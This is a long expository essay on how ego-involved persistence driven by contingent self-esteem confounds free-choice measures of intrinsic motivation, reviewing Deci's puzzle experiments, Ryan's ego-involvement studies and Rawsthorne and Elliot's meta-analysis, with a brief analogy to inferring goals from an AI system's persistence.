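# Ego-Involved Persistence as a Confound in Free-Choice Measures of Intrinsic Motivation

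## Free-choice time and the kinds of motivation

Intrinsic motivation is the desire to do an activity because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself. Psychologists cannot observe it directly, so they often infer it from behaviour. They give a person an interesting task, remove every outside reason to continue, leave the room, and time how long the person keeps going. The few minutes when the person is alone and apparently unobserved are called the free-choice period, and the time they spend on the task during it is called free-choice persistence.

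Someone whose self-esteem depends on doing well at a task may continue it after the experimenter leaves because they feel an inner pressure to prove something, perhaps without enjoying it. Psychologists call this ego-involved persistence. It confounds the free-choice measure because it can produce the same amount of free-choice time as intrinsic motivation. A similar problem arises when an observer takes an AI system's persistence at a task as evidence that it has goals of its own.

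### Deci's puzzle experiment

The free-choice measure comes from the doctoral work of the social psychologist Edward Deci. When he began, most experimental psychologists explained behaviour by the rewards and punishments that followed it, but this did not explain play and exploration well. Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico recall in *Beyond Reinforcement*, a retrospective on Deci's study, that animals would put up with pain or forgo food for a chance to explore. In some experiments with primates, rewards disrupted activities that the animals had taken up spontaneously.

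Deci wanted to know how payment affects a person's interest in something they already like doing. In *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971), he described two laboratory experiments with 24 undergraduates each and a field experiment with eight. The laboratory task was the Soma cube, a set of seven pieces that fit together into a cube and many other shapes. By the University of Rochester's account, the puzzle captivated adults and children.

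In the first experiment, each student came for three sessions, at least a day apart, and assembled puzzle pieces to match drawings. After a few puzzles, the experimenter left on the pretext of selecting more materials. The student could do more puzzles, read the magazines in the room, or do anything else. For eight minutes, a hidden observer recorded how many seconds the student worked on the puzzles, and then the session resumed.

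The two groups of students differed only in the middle session, when one group earned a dollar for every puzzle solved and the other neither received nor expected any money. In the third session the experimenter told the paid students that the budget had covered only one day of payment, so again neither group was paid. Deci found that the students who had earned money spent less free-choice time on the puzzles in the third session than in the first, and the unpaid students showed no comparable drop. This is an example of what psychologists call the undermining effect, a fall in intrinsic motivation after a person is rewarded for an interesting activity. With 24 students the difference was only marginally significant, and psychologists later argued at length over the size of the effect.

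In 1972 Deci cut the procedure from three sessions to one. He randomly assigned people to conditions, let them work, and then gave them a single free-choice period. This let him compare groups with each other, so he no longer needed a baseline for each person. Most experimental work on intrinsic motivation since then has relied on some form of the free-choice period.

### What the inference requires

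Ryan and colleagues describe the conditions under which time on a task is supposed to indicate intrinsic motivation. People must be alone and unobserved, free to do as they like, with other activities available and no explicit incentive to continue. If a student keeps working on puzzles when nobody will pay for or check the next one, the reasoning goes, no outside reason remains, so the attraction must lie in the puzzles. Alternatives such as magazines are needed because in an empty room a person might turn to the puzzles out of boredom.

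The measure depends mainly on two conditions. The first is that the contingency, the rule that ties some outcome to the activity, has ended and the participant knows it. Deci used the story about the budget for this purpose. A student who suspected that payment might resume, or that extra puzzles would count for something later, would still have been working for a reward, and the observer's record would have looked the same.

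The other condition is that participants believe nobody is watching. Surveillance can change people's motivation even when it brings no reward or punishment. Deci and Ryan (1987), in *The Support of Autonomy and the Control of Behavior*, a review of the early experiments, cite one study in which a video camera lowered children's intrinsic motivation and another in which a camera lowered college students'. A watcher in the room had a similar effect. A participant who suspects an observer during the free-choice period itself may instead keep working on the puzzles to look diligent.

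Deci's first design only partly met these conditions. He put the free-choice period in the middle of a session, with more puzzles still to come, and Ryan and colleagues concede that participants may have thought they still needed to perform. Moving the period to the end of a single session made this less likely. But meeting both conditions removes only pressure from other people, and the elimination argument also requires that participants not be pressuring themselves.

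### Pressure from inside

Deci and Richard Ryan, his colleague at the University of Rochester, developed self-determination theory, an account of human motivation that grew out of the reward experiments. They call motivation extrinsic whenever a person acts for a consequence separable from the activity. Such consequences include money and also relief from guilt, which doesn't have to come from another person.

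Deci, Ryan and Williams (1996), in *Need Satisfaction and the Self-Regulation of Learning*, illustrate the differences with three imaginary schoolgirls on the weekend before a biology exam. One is eager to become a veterinarian and studies willingly because doing well matters to her. Another sits skimming her textbook because her parents want her to study. The third studies very hard. An observer might be delighted with her, but when someone asks why she studied, she says she felt she had to, because she wanted to prove herself, be a model student and live up to her family's standards.

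The veterinarian-to-be is extrinsically motivated too, since she studies for the sake of a career. If she studied because biology fascinated her, her motivation would be intrinsic. She differs from the others in how far she has made the reason for studying her own. Deci and colleagues call this process internalization, and they distinguish four kinds of extrinsic regulation by how far it has gone. In external regulation, internalization has not begun, and the person acts because of rewards, punishments or demands from outside. In introjected regulation, the person acts from inner pressure such as guilt, shame or a need to prove their worth. In identified regulation, the person accepts the activity as important, even if it is dull. In integrated regulation, the person has also brought that acceptance into line with their other values.

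Ryan and Connell turned most of this scheme into a questionnaire for schoolchildren in 1989. It lists possible reasons for doing homework and classwork, and the children rate how true each reason is for them.

| Kind of motivation | Why the person acts | Sample reason from the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| External regulation | Rewards, punishments, other people's demands | "I'll get in trouble if I don't" |
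| Introjected regulation | Guilt, shame, a need to prove one's worth | "I would feel bad about myself if I did not" |
| Identified regulation | The person accepts the activity as important | "it's important to me to understand the subject" |
| Integrated regulation | The activity's importance fits the person's other values | None; Ryan and Connell thought it too mature a form for children |
| Intrinsic motivation | Interest or enjoyment | "it is interesting and fun" |

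The children's answers supported the order of the rows, because kinds of regulation close to each other in the scheme correlated more strongly than kinds further apart. Children who scored high on introjected reasons and children who scored high on identified reasons both reported trying hard at school, and their parents described both as motivated. But introjected reasons were associated with anxiety and poor coping after failure, while identified reasons were associated with interest and enjoyment. Though these correlations come from questionnaires and do not establish what caused the anxiety, they suggest that a parent watching a child persist at schoolwork would have trouble telling which kind of reason was behind it.

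Introjection is the kind of regulation that confounds the free-choice measure. Deci and three co-authors define it in *Facilitating Internalization* (1994) as taking in a value or a way of regulating oneself without accepting it as one's own. This definition distinguishes whether a reason operates inside a person from whether the person endorses it. Deci, Ryan and Williams describe introjected regulation as "within the person but external to the self". The girl who studies to prove herself needs no parent in the room because she has adopted her family's standard, but she still experiences it as a demand.

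This way of thinking owes much to the psychologist Richard deCharms, who in 1968 contrasted people who feel that they are the origin of their actions with people who feel like pawns, moved by outside forces. Deci first used the idea to explain why payment might reduce a student's interest in a puzzle. The paid student comes to see the money, rather than the puzzle, as the reason for working. Deci and Ryan then extended the idea to pressures that people put on themselves. Deci, Vallerand and colleagues (1991) count an action as controlled whenever another person or something in the actor's own mind compels it.

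Deci and Ryan give the example of a researcher lying on a beach who has an idea for an experiment and excitedly starts designing it. The same researcher might instead design it out of a nagging sense of having to prove his or her worth. Nobody else is involved in either case, and an observer would see the same behavior.

### Ego involvement and task involvement

Ego involvement, a term Ryan took from the social psychologists Sherif and Cantril, is a state in which a person's sense of worth depends on performing well at a task. In task involvement, by contrast, the person's attention is on the task and their self-worth is not at stake. Deci and colleagues treat ego involvement as a product of introjection, in which people take in strict standards and come to feel worthy only when they meet them.

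In 1982, Ryan induced ego involvement and task involvement in college students by varying the instructions for hidden-figures puzzles, in which the solver looks for a shape concealed in a drawing. He told half of the students that the puzzles reflect creative intelligence and that some IQ tests use them, which he expected to matter a good deal to students at a competitive university. The instructions for the other half directed their attention to the task. The ego-involved students reported more pressure and tension. Ryan and Deci later replicated these results with taped instructions, which they used to rule out the possibility that students were merely trying to please the experimenter.

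In both studies the ego-involved students also spent less time on the puzzles during the free-choice period, as one would expect if pressure reduces interest. These results alone would not make ego involvement a threat to the measure, since little free-choice time would correctly indicate low intrinsic motivation. The difficulty was that people who became ego involved and then did poorly tended to keep going, as Vansteenkiste and Deci (2003) note in *Competitively Contingent Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation*, a study of winners and losers in a competition.

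The educational psychologist John Nicholls drew a related distinction based on what people mean by ability. In *Achievement motivation* (1984), he observed that people can judge their ability against their own earlier performance, so that any gain in mastery shows competence, or against other people's ability, so that improving is not enough. He linked task involvement to the first way of judging ability and ego involvement to the second. He predicted that task-involved people would choose moderately difficult tasks, whereas ego-involved people would choose either very easy ones, where they can count on success, or very hard ones, where failure is excusable. His evidence for this prediction was indirect and came from other people's studies.

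Nicholls defines ego involvement by comparison with others, and Ryan defines it by self-worth. The two definitions usually apply to the same people, though a person could in principle stake their self-worth on a private standard and so fit only Ryan's. Other researchers use the term more loosely. Sansone, for instance, uses it when an experimenter has merely stressed the value of an activity, and ego involvement in that sense does not lower intrinsic motivation. Ryan thought "superego involvement" might describe his concept better. In what follows, ego involvement means that self-worth is at stake.

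### Asking people directly

Besides timing people, researchers can give them a questionnaire after the task, usually the *Intrinsic Motivation Inventory (IMI)*. Its full version has 45 statements, which participants rate from 1 (not at all true) to 7 (very true). The statements form seven subscales: interest/enjoyment, perceived competence, effort, pressure/tension, perceived choice, value/usefulness and relatedness to other people. If a statement is worded in the opposite direction from its subscale, such as one describing the activity as boring, the researcher subtracts the rating from 8, so a 2 becomes a 6. Each subscale score is the average of its ratings.

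Despite the questionnaire's name, only the interest/enjoyment subscale measures intrinsic motivation. Researchers expect perceived choice and perceived competence to increase with intrinsic motivation, and pressure to decrease. Anyone can tell what the statements measure, so a participant who wants to appear keen can easily do so.

In 1979 Harackiewicz found a correlation of .44 between free-choice time and reported enjoyment, and in 1983 Ryan, Mims and Koestner found one of .42 between free-choice time and reported interest. Deci and Ryan called such correlations strong in their 1987 review, though they acknowledged that researchers had not always found them. The notes that accompany the *Intrinsic Motivation Inventory (IMI)* describe correlations of about .4 between self-reports and behaviour as quite modest. "Quite modest" seems more accurate, since two measures that correlate at .42 share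 less than a fifth of their variation. Some of the remaining variation is surely noise from eight-minute samples of behaviour and careless answers, and some may come from people who kept working for reasons other than interest.

Suppose the girl who studied biology to prove herself sits down in Deci's room. She believes that the puzzles test how clever she is and that she has just done badly at one. The experimenter leaves. She isn't being paid and doesn't know anyone is watching, so both conditions of the measure hold. She ignores the magazines and works on the puzzles for the full eight minutes. The observer records 480 seconds, the same figure as for a student who simply likes the puzzles.

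## How contingent self-esteem keeps people at a task

Deci's experimenter ended the payment with a remark about the budget, so students knew they would no longer be paid for solving the puzzles. An experimenter cannot remove self-esteem as a reward with a similar remark. If a student believes that the puzzles show how clever she is, she can go on believing it after the experimenter has stopped keeping score and left the room. She does not need anyone else to hold her to the standard or check whether she has met it.

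Telling a participant that the puzzles do not measure intelligence might work if she got that idea from the experimenter a few minutes earlier. It would do less for a student who takes any puzzle as a test of herself, and the experimenter usually doesn't know which students those are. Psychologists call the tendency to base one's worth on meeting certain standards contingent self-esteem. Van der Kaap-Deeder, Wouters and colleagues (2016), in *The Pursuit of Self-Esteem and Its Motivational Implications*, treat it as a fairly stable trait. They distinguish it from introjected regulation, which is a person's reason for doing a particular activity and can involve guilt as well as self-worth. Someone with the trait already bases her worth on such standards when she enters the laboratory. *Planting the seed*, a paper on excessive studying and burnout, recounts interviews in which people with burnout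 summed up this condition on their worth as "I am what I achieve".

Deci and Ryan argue that when rewards or similar events control behaviour, the behaviour tends to last only as long as those events do. They cite Dienstbier and Leak's study of a weight-loss programme, whose members lost weight with rewards and regained much of it when the rewards stopped. The free-choice period relies on this rule. But internal pressure is still present after the experimenter leaves, so by the same rule the work should continue.

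### From a missed standard to more work

The process begins with a standard, which may come from an instruction, such as the remark that a puzzle reflects creative intelligence, or from years of family expectations. If a student's self-worth depends on meeting the standard, falling short makes her think less of herself as a person as well as of her skill at puzzles. Solving a few more puzzles would let her change that judgment, so she starts another and compares the new result with the standard. If she solves enough, the threat to her self-worth is gone, along with her reason for working, and she may stop and read a magazine instead. If she keeps failing, she may go on until the experimenter returns or she finds an excuse to stop. Vansteenkiste and Deci describe people in this state as resolved and determined, but tense about having to do well.

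Success and failure affect interest differently from the need to prove oneself. Deci and Ryan's review of the early experiments found that praise for competence can raise intrinsic motivation, as long as people do not experience the praise as pressure. Negative feedback lowers it, they argue, because people come to feel unable to do the task. Praise can therefore sustain a student's interest while removing her need to prove herself, and negative feedback can increase that need while weakening her interest. This makes it hard for psychologists to infer interest from behaviour, since a student may work longest when she likes the task least.

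Each step has some support. Van der Kaap-Deeder and colleagues review earlier research in which students who staked their self-esteem on academic success lost more of it over bad grades than they gained from good ones, and also spent more hours studying. In their own survey of 641 Belgian pupils, most of them about 14, those with more contingent self-esteem reported working harder in class and feeling more anxious about tests. These are correlations, and pupils might both work hard and worry because they care a great deal about school for other reasons.

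Evidence that people persist to relieve a threat to their worth is harder to get. Vohs, Park and Schmeichel (2013), in *Self-Affirmation Can Enable Goal Disengagement*, built on earlier findings that people put more time and resources into a losing course of action after a threat to their self-regard. If stubbornness is a defence, they reasoned, people who have just bolstered their self-regard in another way should find it easier to quit. They asked 52 adults to rank nine values and characteristics, such as business skills and relationships with friends and family. Half then wrote about why their top-ranked value mattered to them, an exercise known as self-affirmation, while the others wrote about their fifth-ranked value. Everyone then described a current personal goal and imagined having to give it up. On a scale from 1 to 5, where higher scores meant letting go more readily, the affirmed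 group averaged 3.17 and the other group 2.85.

That difference is modest, and people only imagined quitting. But in three further experiments with real tasks, people who had affirmed themselves and then failed also lost motivation and performed worse. In one of them, the loss carried over to a new, related task.

These results fit the idea that people who fail keep going to repair their sense of worth, since someone who has already repaired it has less reason to continue. Vohs and colleagues instead think that affirmed people take the failure at face value, conclude that they are less capable of reaching the goal, and ease off. In their fourth experiment, affirmed participants who failed did feel less capable, which supports this explanation. The two explanations are compatible up to a point, since both imply that people who have not affirmed themselves resist the bad news. Vohs and colleagues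 did not separate the effect of relieving a threat to self-worth from the effect of an honest change of mind about one's ability.

One result goes against this account. In a second study, van der Kaap-Deeder and colleagues gave 72 university students tangram puzzles, in which the solver arranges flat pieces into a given shape, along with either positive or negative feedback. Students with more contingent self-esteem were tenser, as expected, but they persevered less, and the kind of feedback made no difference. If they had been trying to repair their self-worth, negative feedback should have kept them at the puzzles. Perhaps the tangrams did not matter enough to them, since the researchers measured contingent self-esteem in general, and a student may stake her worth on grades or friendships but not on tangrams. Tense people may also sometimes get relief by leaving. Contingent self-esteem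 is therefore not enough by itself to predict that someone will stay. The person must also see the task as a test and believe that more work could change the result.

### What one stopwatch reading adds up

The free-choice measure can be written as a sum:

T = I + P + V

T, the time on the observer's stopwatch, is the sum of I, P and V. I is the time a person spends on the task out of interest, P is the time she spends under pressure to protect or restore her self-worth, and V is the time she spends because she values the task. Deci and Ryan's example of valuing is a person who loves a clean house and willingly cleans it without enjoying the cleaning. In the puzzle room, an example might be a future architect who thinks spatial puzzles are good practice. The sum leaves out time spent for money or to please the experimenter, because a well-run free-choice period is supposed to reduce that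 time to zero.

The observer knows only T. A reading of 240 seconds could be 240 seconds of interest, 60 of interest and 180 of pressure, or any other combination with the same total. A more accurate stopwatch would not help. A larger sample would give a more precise estimate of the average T, but that average has the same three parts.

Researchers usually compare groups, which cancels out the unwanted parts if P and V are the same in both groups. But ego involvement is supposed to change P, the pressure term, so P cannot be expected to cancel in these experiments. The invented figures below, in seconds, show what can happen when ego involvement always reduces interest by 80 seconds and only the amount of pressure varies.

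| Group | Interest | Pressure | Value | Stopwatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-involved | 180 | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| Ego-involved, little pressure | 100 | 30 | 20 | 150 |
| Ego-involved, moderate pressure | 100 | 80 | 20 | 200 |
| Ego-involved, strong pressure | 100 | 150 | 20 | 270 |

An observer who treats time spent on the puzzles as a measure of interest would underestimate the damage to intrinsic motivation under weak pressure, miss it entirely under moderate pressure, and conclude under strong pressure that ego involvement had made the puzzles more attractive.

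The sum is a simplification in two ways, both of which make its parts even harder to recover from the total. First, people can have more than one reason for working at once. A student who would have stayed for the whole period either out of interest or to prove herself does not work twice as long when she has both reasons, and there is no obvious way to divide her time between them. Second, the terms influence one another. Pressure may reduce interest, which is what Ryan set out to show. It may also go along with valuing the work. In the survey of Belgian pupils, those with more contingent self-esteem scored higher on both controlled and autonomous reasons for studying. Van der Kaap-Deeder and colleagues had expected something like this, since people who base their self-worth on a result may come to care about the work itself.

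### Ryan's hidden-figures experiment

Ryan began studying ego involvement to find out whether people can undermine their own interest, as someone paying them can. In *Control and information in the intrapersonal sphere* (1982), 128 undergraduates worked on hidden-figures puzzles after hearing either ego-involving remarks about creative intelligence or task-involving instructions.

Each student then did three puzzles and received feedback on them. Half received informational feedback, which in Deci and Ryan's usage affirms competence without pressing the person towards a result. The other half received controlling feedback, praise that conveyed an expectation, such as "Excellent, you did just as you should." Ryan also varied the source of the feedback, so that half of the students received it from the experimenter and half gave it to themselves. Crossing the three factors gave eight groups,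 or about 16 students in each if the groups were equal.

Students then had a free-choice period and completed a questionnaire about their interest and attitudes. Those who had received controlling feedback showed less intrinsic motivation than those who had received informational feedback, whether they gave themselves the feedback or received it from someone else. Ego involvement also lowered free-choice time and raised tension.

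Ryan took this to mean that people can pressure themselves much as others pressure them, and that doing so reduces their interest in the same way. The design supported this conclusion well, because self-administered feedback had the same effect as feedback from the experimenter.

The inference from time to interest was also reasonable here. On this account, pressure to repair one's worth can add to the total time spent on a task but not reduce it. If the ego-involved students worked for less time in total, they must have been less interested in the task or valued it less. Their own reports of tension supported this inference.

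But all the students in this experiment received positive feedback, some in a friendly form and some in a bossy one. Either kind of praise confirms to an ego-involved student that she is clever, so she no longer needs to continue. Extra puzzles could add little except a chance of spoiling her record. The pressure to prove herself was probably close to zero when the observer began timing, so the time she spent on the puzzles mostly reflected interest.

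### Mirrors and cameras

In 1985, Robert Plant and Ryan studied self-imposed pressure using Duval and Wicklund's idea of objective self-awareness, a state in which people are aware of themselves as objects, as another person would see them. Plant and Ryan thought that people in this state watch themselves and begin to act as though someone were judging them. They expected this to reduce interest, as a real observer does.

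In the experiment, a third of the students worked in front of a mirror, a third in front of a video camera, and a third with neither. Within each group, some students received ego-involving instructions and the others task-involving ones. Once again, the ego-involved students showed less intrinsic motivation than the task-involved students.

Self-awareness also lowered intrinsic motivation. Students who had worked in front of the camera showed the least, followed by those who had worked in front of the mirror, and both groups differed significantly from students who had neither. The mirror is better evidence for pressure from inside, because a camera suggests that somebody else may see the recording. Plant and Ryan had also measured public self-consciousness beforehand, meaning a person's general tendency to see herself through other people's eyes. Students who scored higher on it showed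 less intrinsic motivation, so some of the pressure may again have come from a trait they already had.

### Why the early results hid the problem

The theory behind these experiments predicted that internal pressure would reduce intrinsic motivation just as external pressure does. In Ryan's experiment, the ego-involved students spent less free-choice time on the puzzles and reported more tension, and Plant and Ryan found a similar effect. Because the free-choice and self-report measures agreed, researchers had no reason to doubt the free-choice measure. In their 1987 review, Deci and Ryan listed ego involvement alongside rewards, deadlines and surveillance as something that undermines interest.

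Like a payment, ego involvement adds pressure and can spoil an activity that people would otherwise enjoy. This similarity made the problem easy to overlook, because psychologists would naturally measure both effects the same way, by waiting until the pressure is over and then timing what people do. The experimenter decides when the pressure from a payment ends, but when the pressure from ego involvement ends depends on what participants have concluded about themselves. In Ryan's 1982 experiment, praise had probably relieved this pressure before the free-choice period began.

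The friendly and the controlling praise both told students that they had succeeded, so neither could have revealed the effect of pressure. To detect it, experimenters needed ego-involved students who entered the free-choice period unsure whether they had done well. When later experimenters created these conditions, the difference between the groups reversed.

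## Three experiments in which feedback decided who kept working

Every student in Ryan's 1982 experiment heard praise before the free-choice period began. Ryan, Koestner and Deci (1991), in *Ego-involved persistence*, asked what happens to people who hear none. They reasoned that praise gives an ego-involved person the proof of competence she was working for, whereas nonconfirming feedback, such as a middling or low score, does not. Without that proof, they thought, she persists in the hope of seeing her performance improve, which would give her "a kind of self-administered positive feedback" (quoted in Koestner and Zuckerman, 1994, *Causality Orientations, Failure, and Achievement*).

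Praise should bring the pressure term in the stopwatch sum close to zero, so ego-involved people should stop sooner than task-involved people who have heard the same praise. Nonconfirming feedback leaves the pressure in place, but the theory does not specify how strong it is.

So the theory predicts which group will persist longer only when people have been praised. Without praise, it predicts that the gap between the groups will shrink, vanish or reverse. When Rawsthorne and Elliot (1999) pooled the experiments on this question in *Achievement Goals and Intrinsic Motivation*, they therefore counted equal persistence as support, as well as longer persistence by the ego-involved group. That makes the prediction easier to satisfy than the word "reversal" suggests. Reported interest, by contrast, should be lower among ego-involved people whatever feedback they hear afterwards, because the pressure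 has already reduced their enjoyment.

### Praise, a poor score, and no feedback

In all three experiments some participants became ego-involved and others task-involved. Rawsthorne and Elliot note that researchers in this line followed Ryan in introducing the activity as a test of intelligence or another valued quality.

In Experiment 1 both groups received the same positive feedback, yet the ego-involved group spent less of the free-choice period on the task than the task-involved group did, as in 1982. Praise ordinarily keeps people at a task. *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) found that positive feedback raised free-choice behaviour by about a third of a standard deviation and reported interest by nearly as much.

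In Experiment 2 the participants received nonconfirming feedback, and this time the ego-involved group persisted longer, as in the invented example with strong pressure.

In Experiment 3, Ryan, Koestner and Deci gave positive feedback to some participants in each group and no feedback to the rest. After positive feedback, the ego-involved participants "tended to show less free-choice persistence" than the task-involved, and without feedback they tended to show more. Psychologists often write "tended" when a difference is not statistically significant, and here the word seems to apply to both differences.

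The abstract and the later accounts by Koestner and Zuckerman and by Vansteenkiste and Deci give the direction of these differences but not the number of participants, the free-choice times in seconds or the size of the correlations. Rawsthorne and Elliot's pooled analysis, which includes these experiments, is the best guide to how large the reversal might be.

### Working longer without enjoying it more

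The claim that ego-involved participants were not intrinsically motivated rests on their self-reports. In Experiments 1 and 2, task-involved participants' persistence was associated with interest, enjoyment and a sense of having chosen the activity, but ego-involved participants' persistence was not. Vansteenkiste and Deci report that free-choice time correlated significantly with reported interest in the conditions where the researchers expected intrinsic motivation, but not where they expected ego-involved persistence.

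Published accounts differ on whether the correlation was missing only after negative feedback. Vansteenkiste and Deci say it was missing among ego-involved people who had done poorly, and Rawsthorne and Elliot likewise describe weakened correlations after nonconfirming feedback. But Ryan, Koestner and Deci report in their abstract that ego-involved participants lacked the expected feelings in both experiments, and therefore after praise too.

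Rawsthorne and Elliot advise researchers to trust free-choice time only when participants have received positive feedback, and to rely on self-reports otherwise. Their advice assumes that praise removes the pressure, so that the remaining time reflects interest. If the praised participants' time did not follow their interest either, praise shortened their persistence without making it a better measure. Another possible explanation is that most of them stopped almost at once, so their times varied too little to correlate strongly with interest.

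Vansteenkiste and Deci, one of whom had run the experiments, also point out that the researchers assigned a motive to each condition, not to each person. Some ego-involved people with poor scores may have kept going because they liked the task, and some task-involved people surely wanted to prove something. The correlations describe groups, so no one could use them to tell why a particular participant had stayed.

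### How much Experiment 3 has to carry

Experiments 1 and 2 together look like a crossover, in which ego-involved people persisted less than other participants after praise and more after a poor score. But each experiment shows only half of this pattern, so other differences between them, such as who volunteered or how an experimenter delivered the feedback, could have contributed to the change. Only Experiment 3 randomly varied both ego involvement and feedback, and there the differences were tendencies.

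The claim can still hold if each difference is weak on its own. The theory requires the gap between ego-involved and task-involved people to change with feedback, which is a statistical interaction. Two gaps in opposite directions can each miss significance even when the interaction is significant. The abstract contains no test of the interaction, so it is unclear from the abstract how strongly Experiment 3 supports the crossover.

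Experiment 3 also replaced the poor score with no feedback. A person with a low score knows she has fallen short, while a person who has heard nothing may think she did rather well. None of the three experiments directly compared praise with a poor score.

The reversal in Experiment 2 may also have arisen partly because the task-involved participants, who had received the poor score too, lost interest and gave up. In a meta-analysis of 79 studies, *The Effect of Negative Feedback on Motivation*, Fong (2014) found that negative feedback lowered intrinsic motivation and perceived competence compared with positive feedback. Pressure could have kept the ego-involved group persisting at roughly its usual level while the task-involved group dropped below it.

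To rule this out, researchers have to test whether ego-involved people who were not praised work longer than those who were. Fong found much smaller effects when he compared negative feedback with neutral feedback or none, so people who get no feedback probably lose less interest than people who get negative feedback. In that respect, the no-feedback condition of Experiment 3 was a cleaner choice than the poor score.

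### Students who feel pressured by disposition

Koestner and Zuckerman compared success and failure within one kind of person. Koestner had worked on the 1991 experiments, so this is not an independent replication. They used a questionnaire to sort 166 introductory psychology students by their usual way of regulating themselves, rather than inducing ego involvement. Autonomous students act on their own interests and goals. Controlled students respond to rewards and to what they feel they should do. Impersonal students doubt that they can get the results they want.

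The students worked on ten word mazes, in which the solver looks for a path of letters that spells a word. The experimenter then gave them invented scores, telling some that they had done well, with a 92, and others that they had done poorly, with a 39. Half of the students received the score as a percentile, which compared them with other students, and the other half as the percentage of puzzles they had solved. The experimenter left, supposedly to fetch questionnaires, and a second experimenter watched through a one-way mirror for 60 seconds. Meanwhile, the student could do three more puzzles or read a magazine.

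Controlled students showed more motivation after failure than after success. Autonomous students showed about the same amount either way, and impersonal students showed somewhat less after failure, though this difference was not quite significant. Because the comparison between failure and success, which the 1991 abstract lacks, is made here within the controlled group, a drop in motivation in some other group cannot explain the result.

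Their extra effort did not come from enjoyment. Before and after the puzzles, students rated their interest, competence and freedom from pressure on a seven-point scale. Among controlled students, the average fell from 4.33 to 3.19 for those who failed and barely changed for those who succeeded. Those who stayed longest after failing also tended to report the largest drop, with a correlation of −.34. Among autonomous students the correlation was .20, which with 28 students was not distinguishable from zero. The negative correlation could have two explanations, because students filled in the second questionnaire after the free-choice period. Unhappy students may have kept going to make up for failing, or spending more time on puzzles they thought they were bad at may have made them unhappier.

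Two details weaken the study as support for the 1991 result. Koestner and Zuckerman's measure of motivation combined free-choice time with performance on a later set of path mazes, so the higher score after failure does not reflect persistence alone. The instructions about comparison with others, the closest the study came to an ego-involving induction, did not change how students responded to failure. If ranking people against each other were enough to make them ego-involved, the students who received percentiles should have worked longer after a poor one.

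Perhaps the ranking was too mild. The experimenter never described the mazes as a test of intelligence, so a student could rank low without thinking less of herself. Students' existing dispositions mattered more. In an earlier survey of 60 students, Koestner and Zuckerman had found that among those who wanted good grades above all, half of those who trusted their intelligence were controlled, while more than half of those who doubted it were impersonal.

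This fits the way the two groups responded to failure. A poor score troubles a person only if she cares about the result, and she has no reason to try again unless she believes she can do better. Koestner and Zuckerman regard a 39th-percentile result as a mild setback and expect that controlled students would give up, as impersonal ones do, after harsher or repeated failure, but they did not test this. In Van der Kaap-Deeder and colleagues' tangram study, students with contingent self-esteem persevered less whatever the feedback, which is further reason not to assume that pressure and persistence go together.

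### What the pooled experiments add

Rawsthorne and Elliot collected 23 experiments published up to 1997. They grouped ego involvement with other performance goals, in which people aim to show ability, and task involvement with mastery goals, in which people aim to learn or improve. They sorted the comparisons by whether participants had received feedback that confirmed their competence, and classed both negative feedback and no feedback as nonconfirming.

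The table gives the average difference, in standard deviations, between people with performance goals and people with mastery goals. A negative number means that people with performance goals persisted less or reported less interest.

| Feedback | Free-choice persistence | Reported interest |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming | −0.26 (15 comparisons) | −0.13 (17 comparisons) |
| Nonconfirming | +0.03 (8 comparisons) | −0.11 (9 comparisons) |

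Feedback significantly changed persistence but had little effect on reported interest, as Ryan, Koestner and Deci had predicted. However, the gap in persistence closed without reversing. With nonconfirming feedback, the plausible range for the average is −0.17 to +0.24, so there could be a small difference in either direction.

The figures for reported interest leave out three classroom studies by Ruth Butler and a colleague, in which performance goals lowered interest by more than one standard deviation. With those studies included, the nonconfirming figure for interest becomes −0.66. Rawsthorne and Elliot set them apart because the same researcher had led all three with similar methods, and because their extreme results could have distorted the averages. They think the effects were probably so large because the pupils worked in their own classrooms, among their classmates.

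The near-zero average probably combines studies with opposite results. Of the eight nonconfirming comparisons, two used instructions that tied the task to a prized ability. In the other six, experimenters told people only that they would be compared with others. Rawsthorne and Elliot give enough averages to estimate the two kinds separately. The average for persistence was −0.06 across all nine ego-involving comparisons and −0.18 across the seven with confirming feedback. The remaining two, which had nonconfirming feedback, must therefore have had a positive average, about +0.36 if all the comparisons carried equal weight. By the same method, the six milder comparisons average about −0.10.

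This rough estimate suggests that the reversal occurs when self-worth is at stake but not when people only expect a ranking, which would also explain why percentiles had so little effect in Koestner and Zuckerman's study. But the estimate rests on two comparisons, and at least one of them was the no-feedback half of Experiment 3, which Rawsthorne and Elliot entered separately from the praise half. The pooled analysis therefore provides good independent evidence that feedback matters, but hardly any that ego-involved people persist longer than others when they receive no praise.

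Rawsthorne and Elliot favour dividing performance goals instead by whether people hope to do well or mainly want to avoid doing badly. In the nonconfirming comparisons, people hoping to do well persisted somewhat longer than people with mastery goals (+0.16), and people trying to avoid doing badly persisted for less time (−0.33). Only two comparisons involved avoidance, and in some experiments Rawsthorne and Elliot had inferred an avoidance goal from negative feedback given early in the task. Still, the pattern resembles Koestner and Zuckerman's finding that students who trusted their ability tried harder after failure and students who doubted it gave up.

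It may also settle a conflict with earlier work. The psychologist Carol Dweck and others had found that people with performance goals tend to withdraw after failure, which seems to contradict ego-involved persistence. Rawsthorne and Elliot suggest that the people who withdraw may be those trying to avoid failure. They also suggest that privacy matters, because someone alone in a laboratory can try again without risking embarrassment, whereas someone being watched may prefer to stop before she fails again.

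### An experiment without feedback that went the other way

Plant and Ryan's experiment with mirrors and cameras does not fit easily with Experiment 3, in which ego-involved people who received no feedback tended to persist more. Plant and Ryan report no performance feedback, yet their ego-involved students persisted less than the task-involved ones.

The mirrors and cameras might help explain the low average. Two thirds of Plant and Ryan's students worked with a mirror or camera meant to make them feel watched, and by Rawsthorne and Elliot's reasoning, such people might stop rather than risk another poor performance. But the remaining third worked with neither. If feedback alone determined whether students kept working, that third should have behaved like the no-feedback group of Experiment 3.

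Another explanation concerns the difficulty of the puzzles. A solver can often see for herself whether she has solved one, so she may know how she did even if the experimenter says nothing. Students who had found the puzzles easy could have entered the free-choice period as satisfied as if someone had praised them, with little left to prove, while students given harder puzzles would have been left wondering. A participant's belief about her performance is supposed to keep her working, and withholding feedback would not determine that belief. This explanation preserves the prediction but makes it harder to test, because almost any result without feedback can be made to fit by supposing that the participants thought they had done well, or badly.

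Chance is a third possible explanation. The persistence results in Rawsthorne and Elliot's nonconfirming class varied no more than expected from sampling error, although a test on eight comparisons can miss real differences. If the effect is weak, two small experiments can easily give conflicting results.

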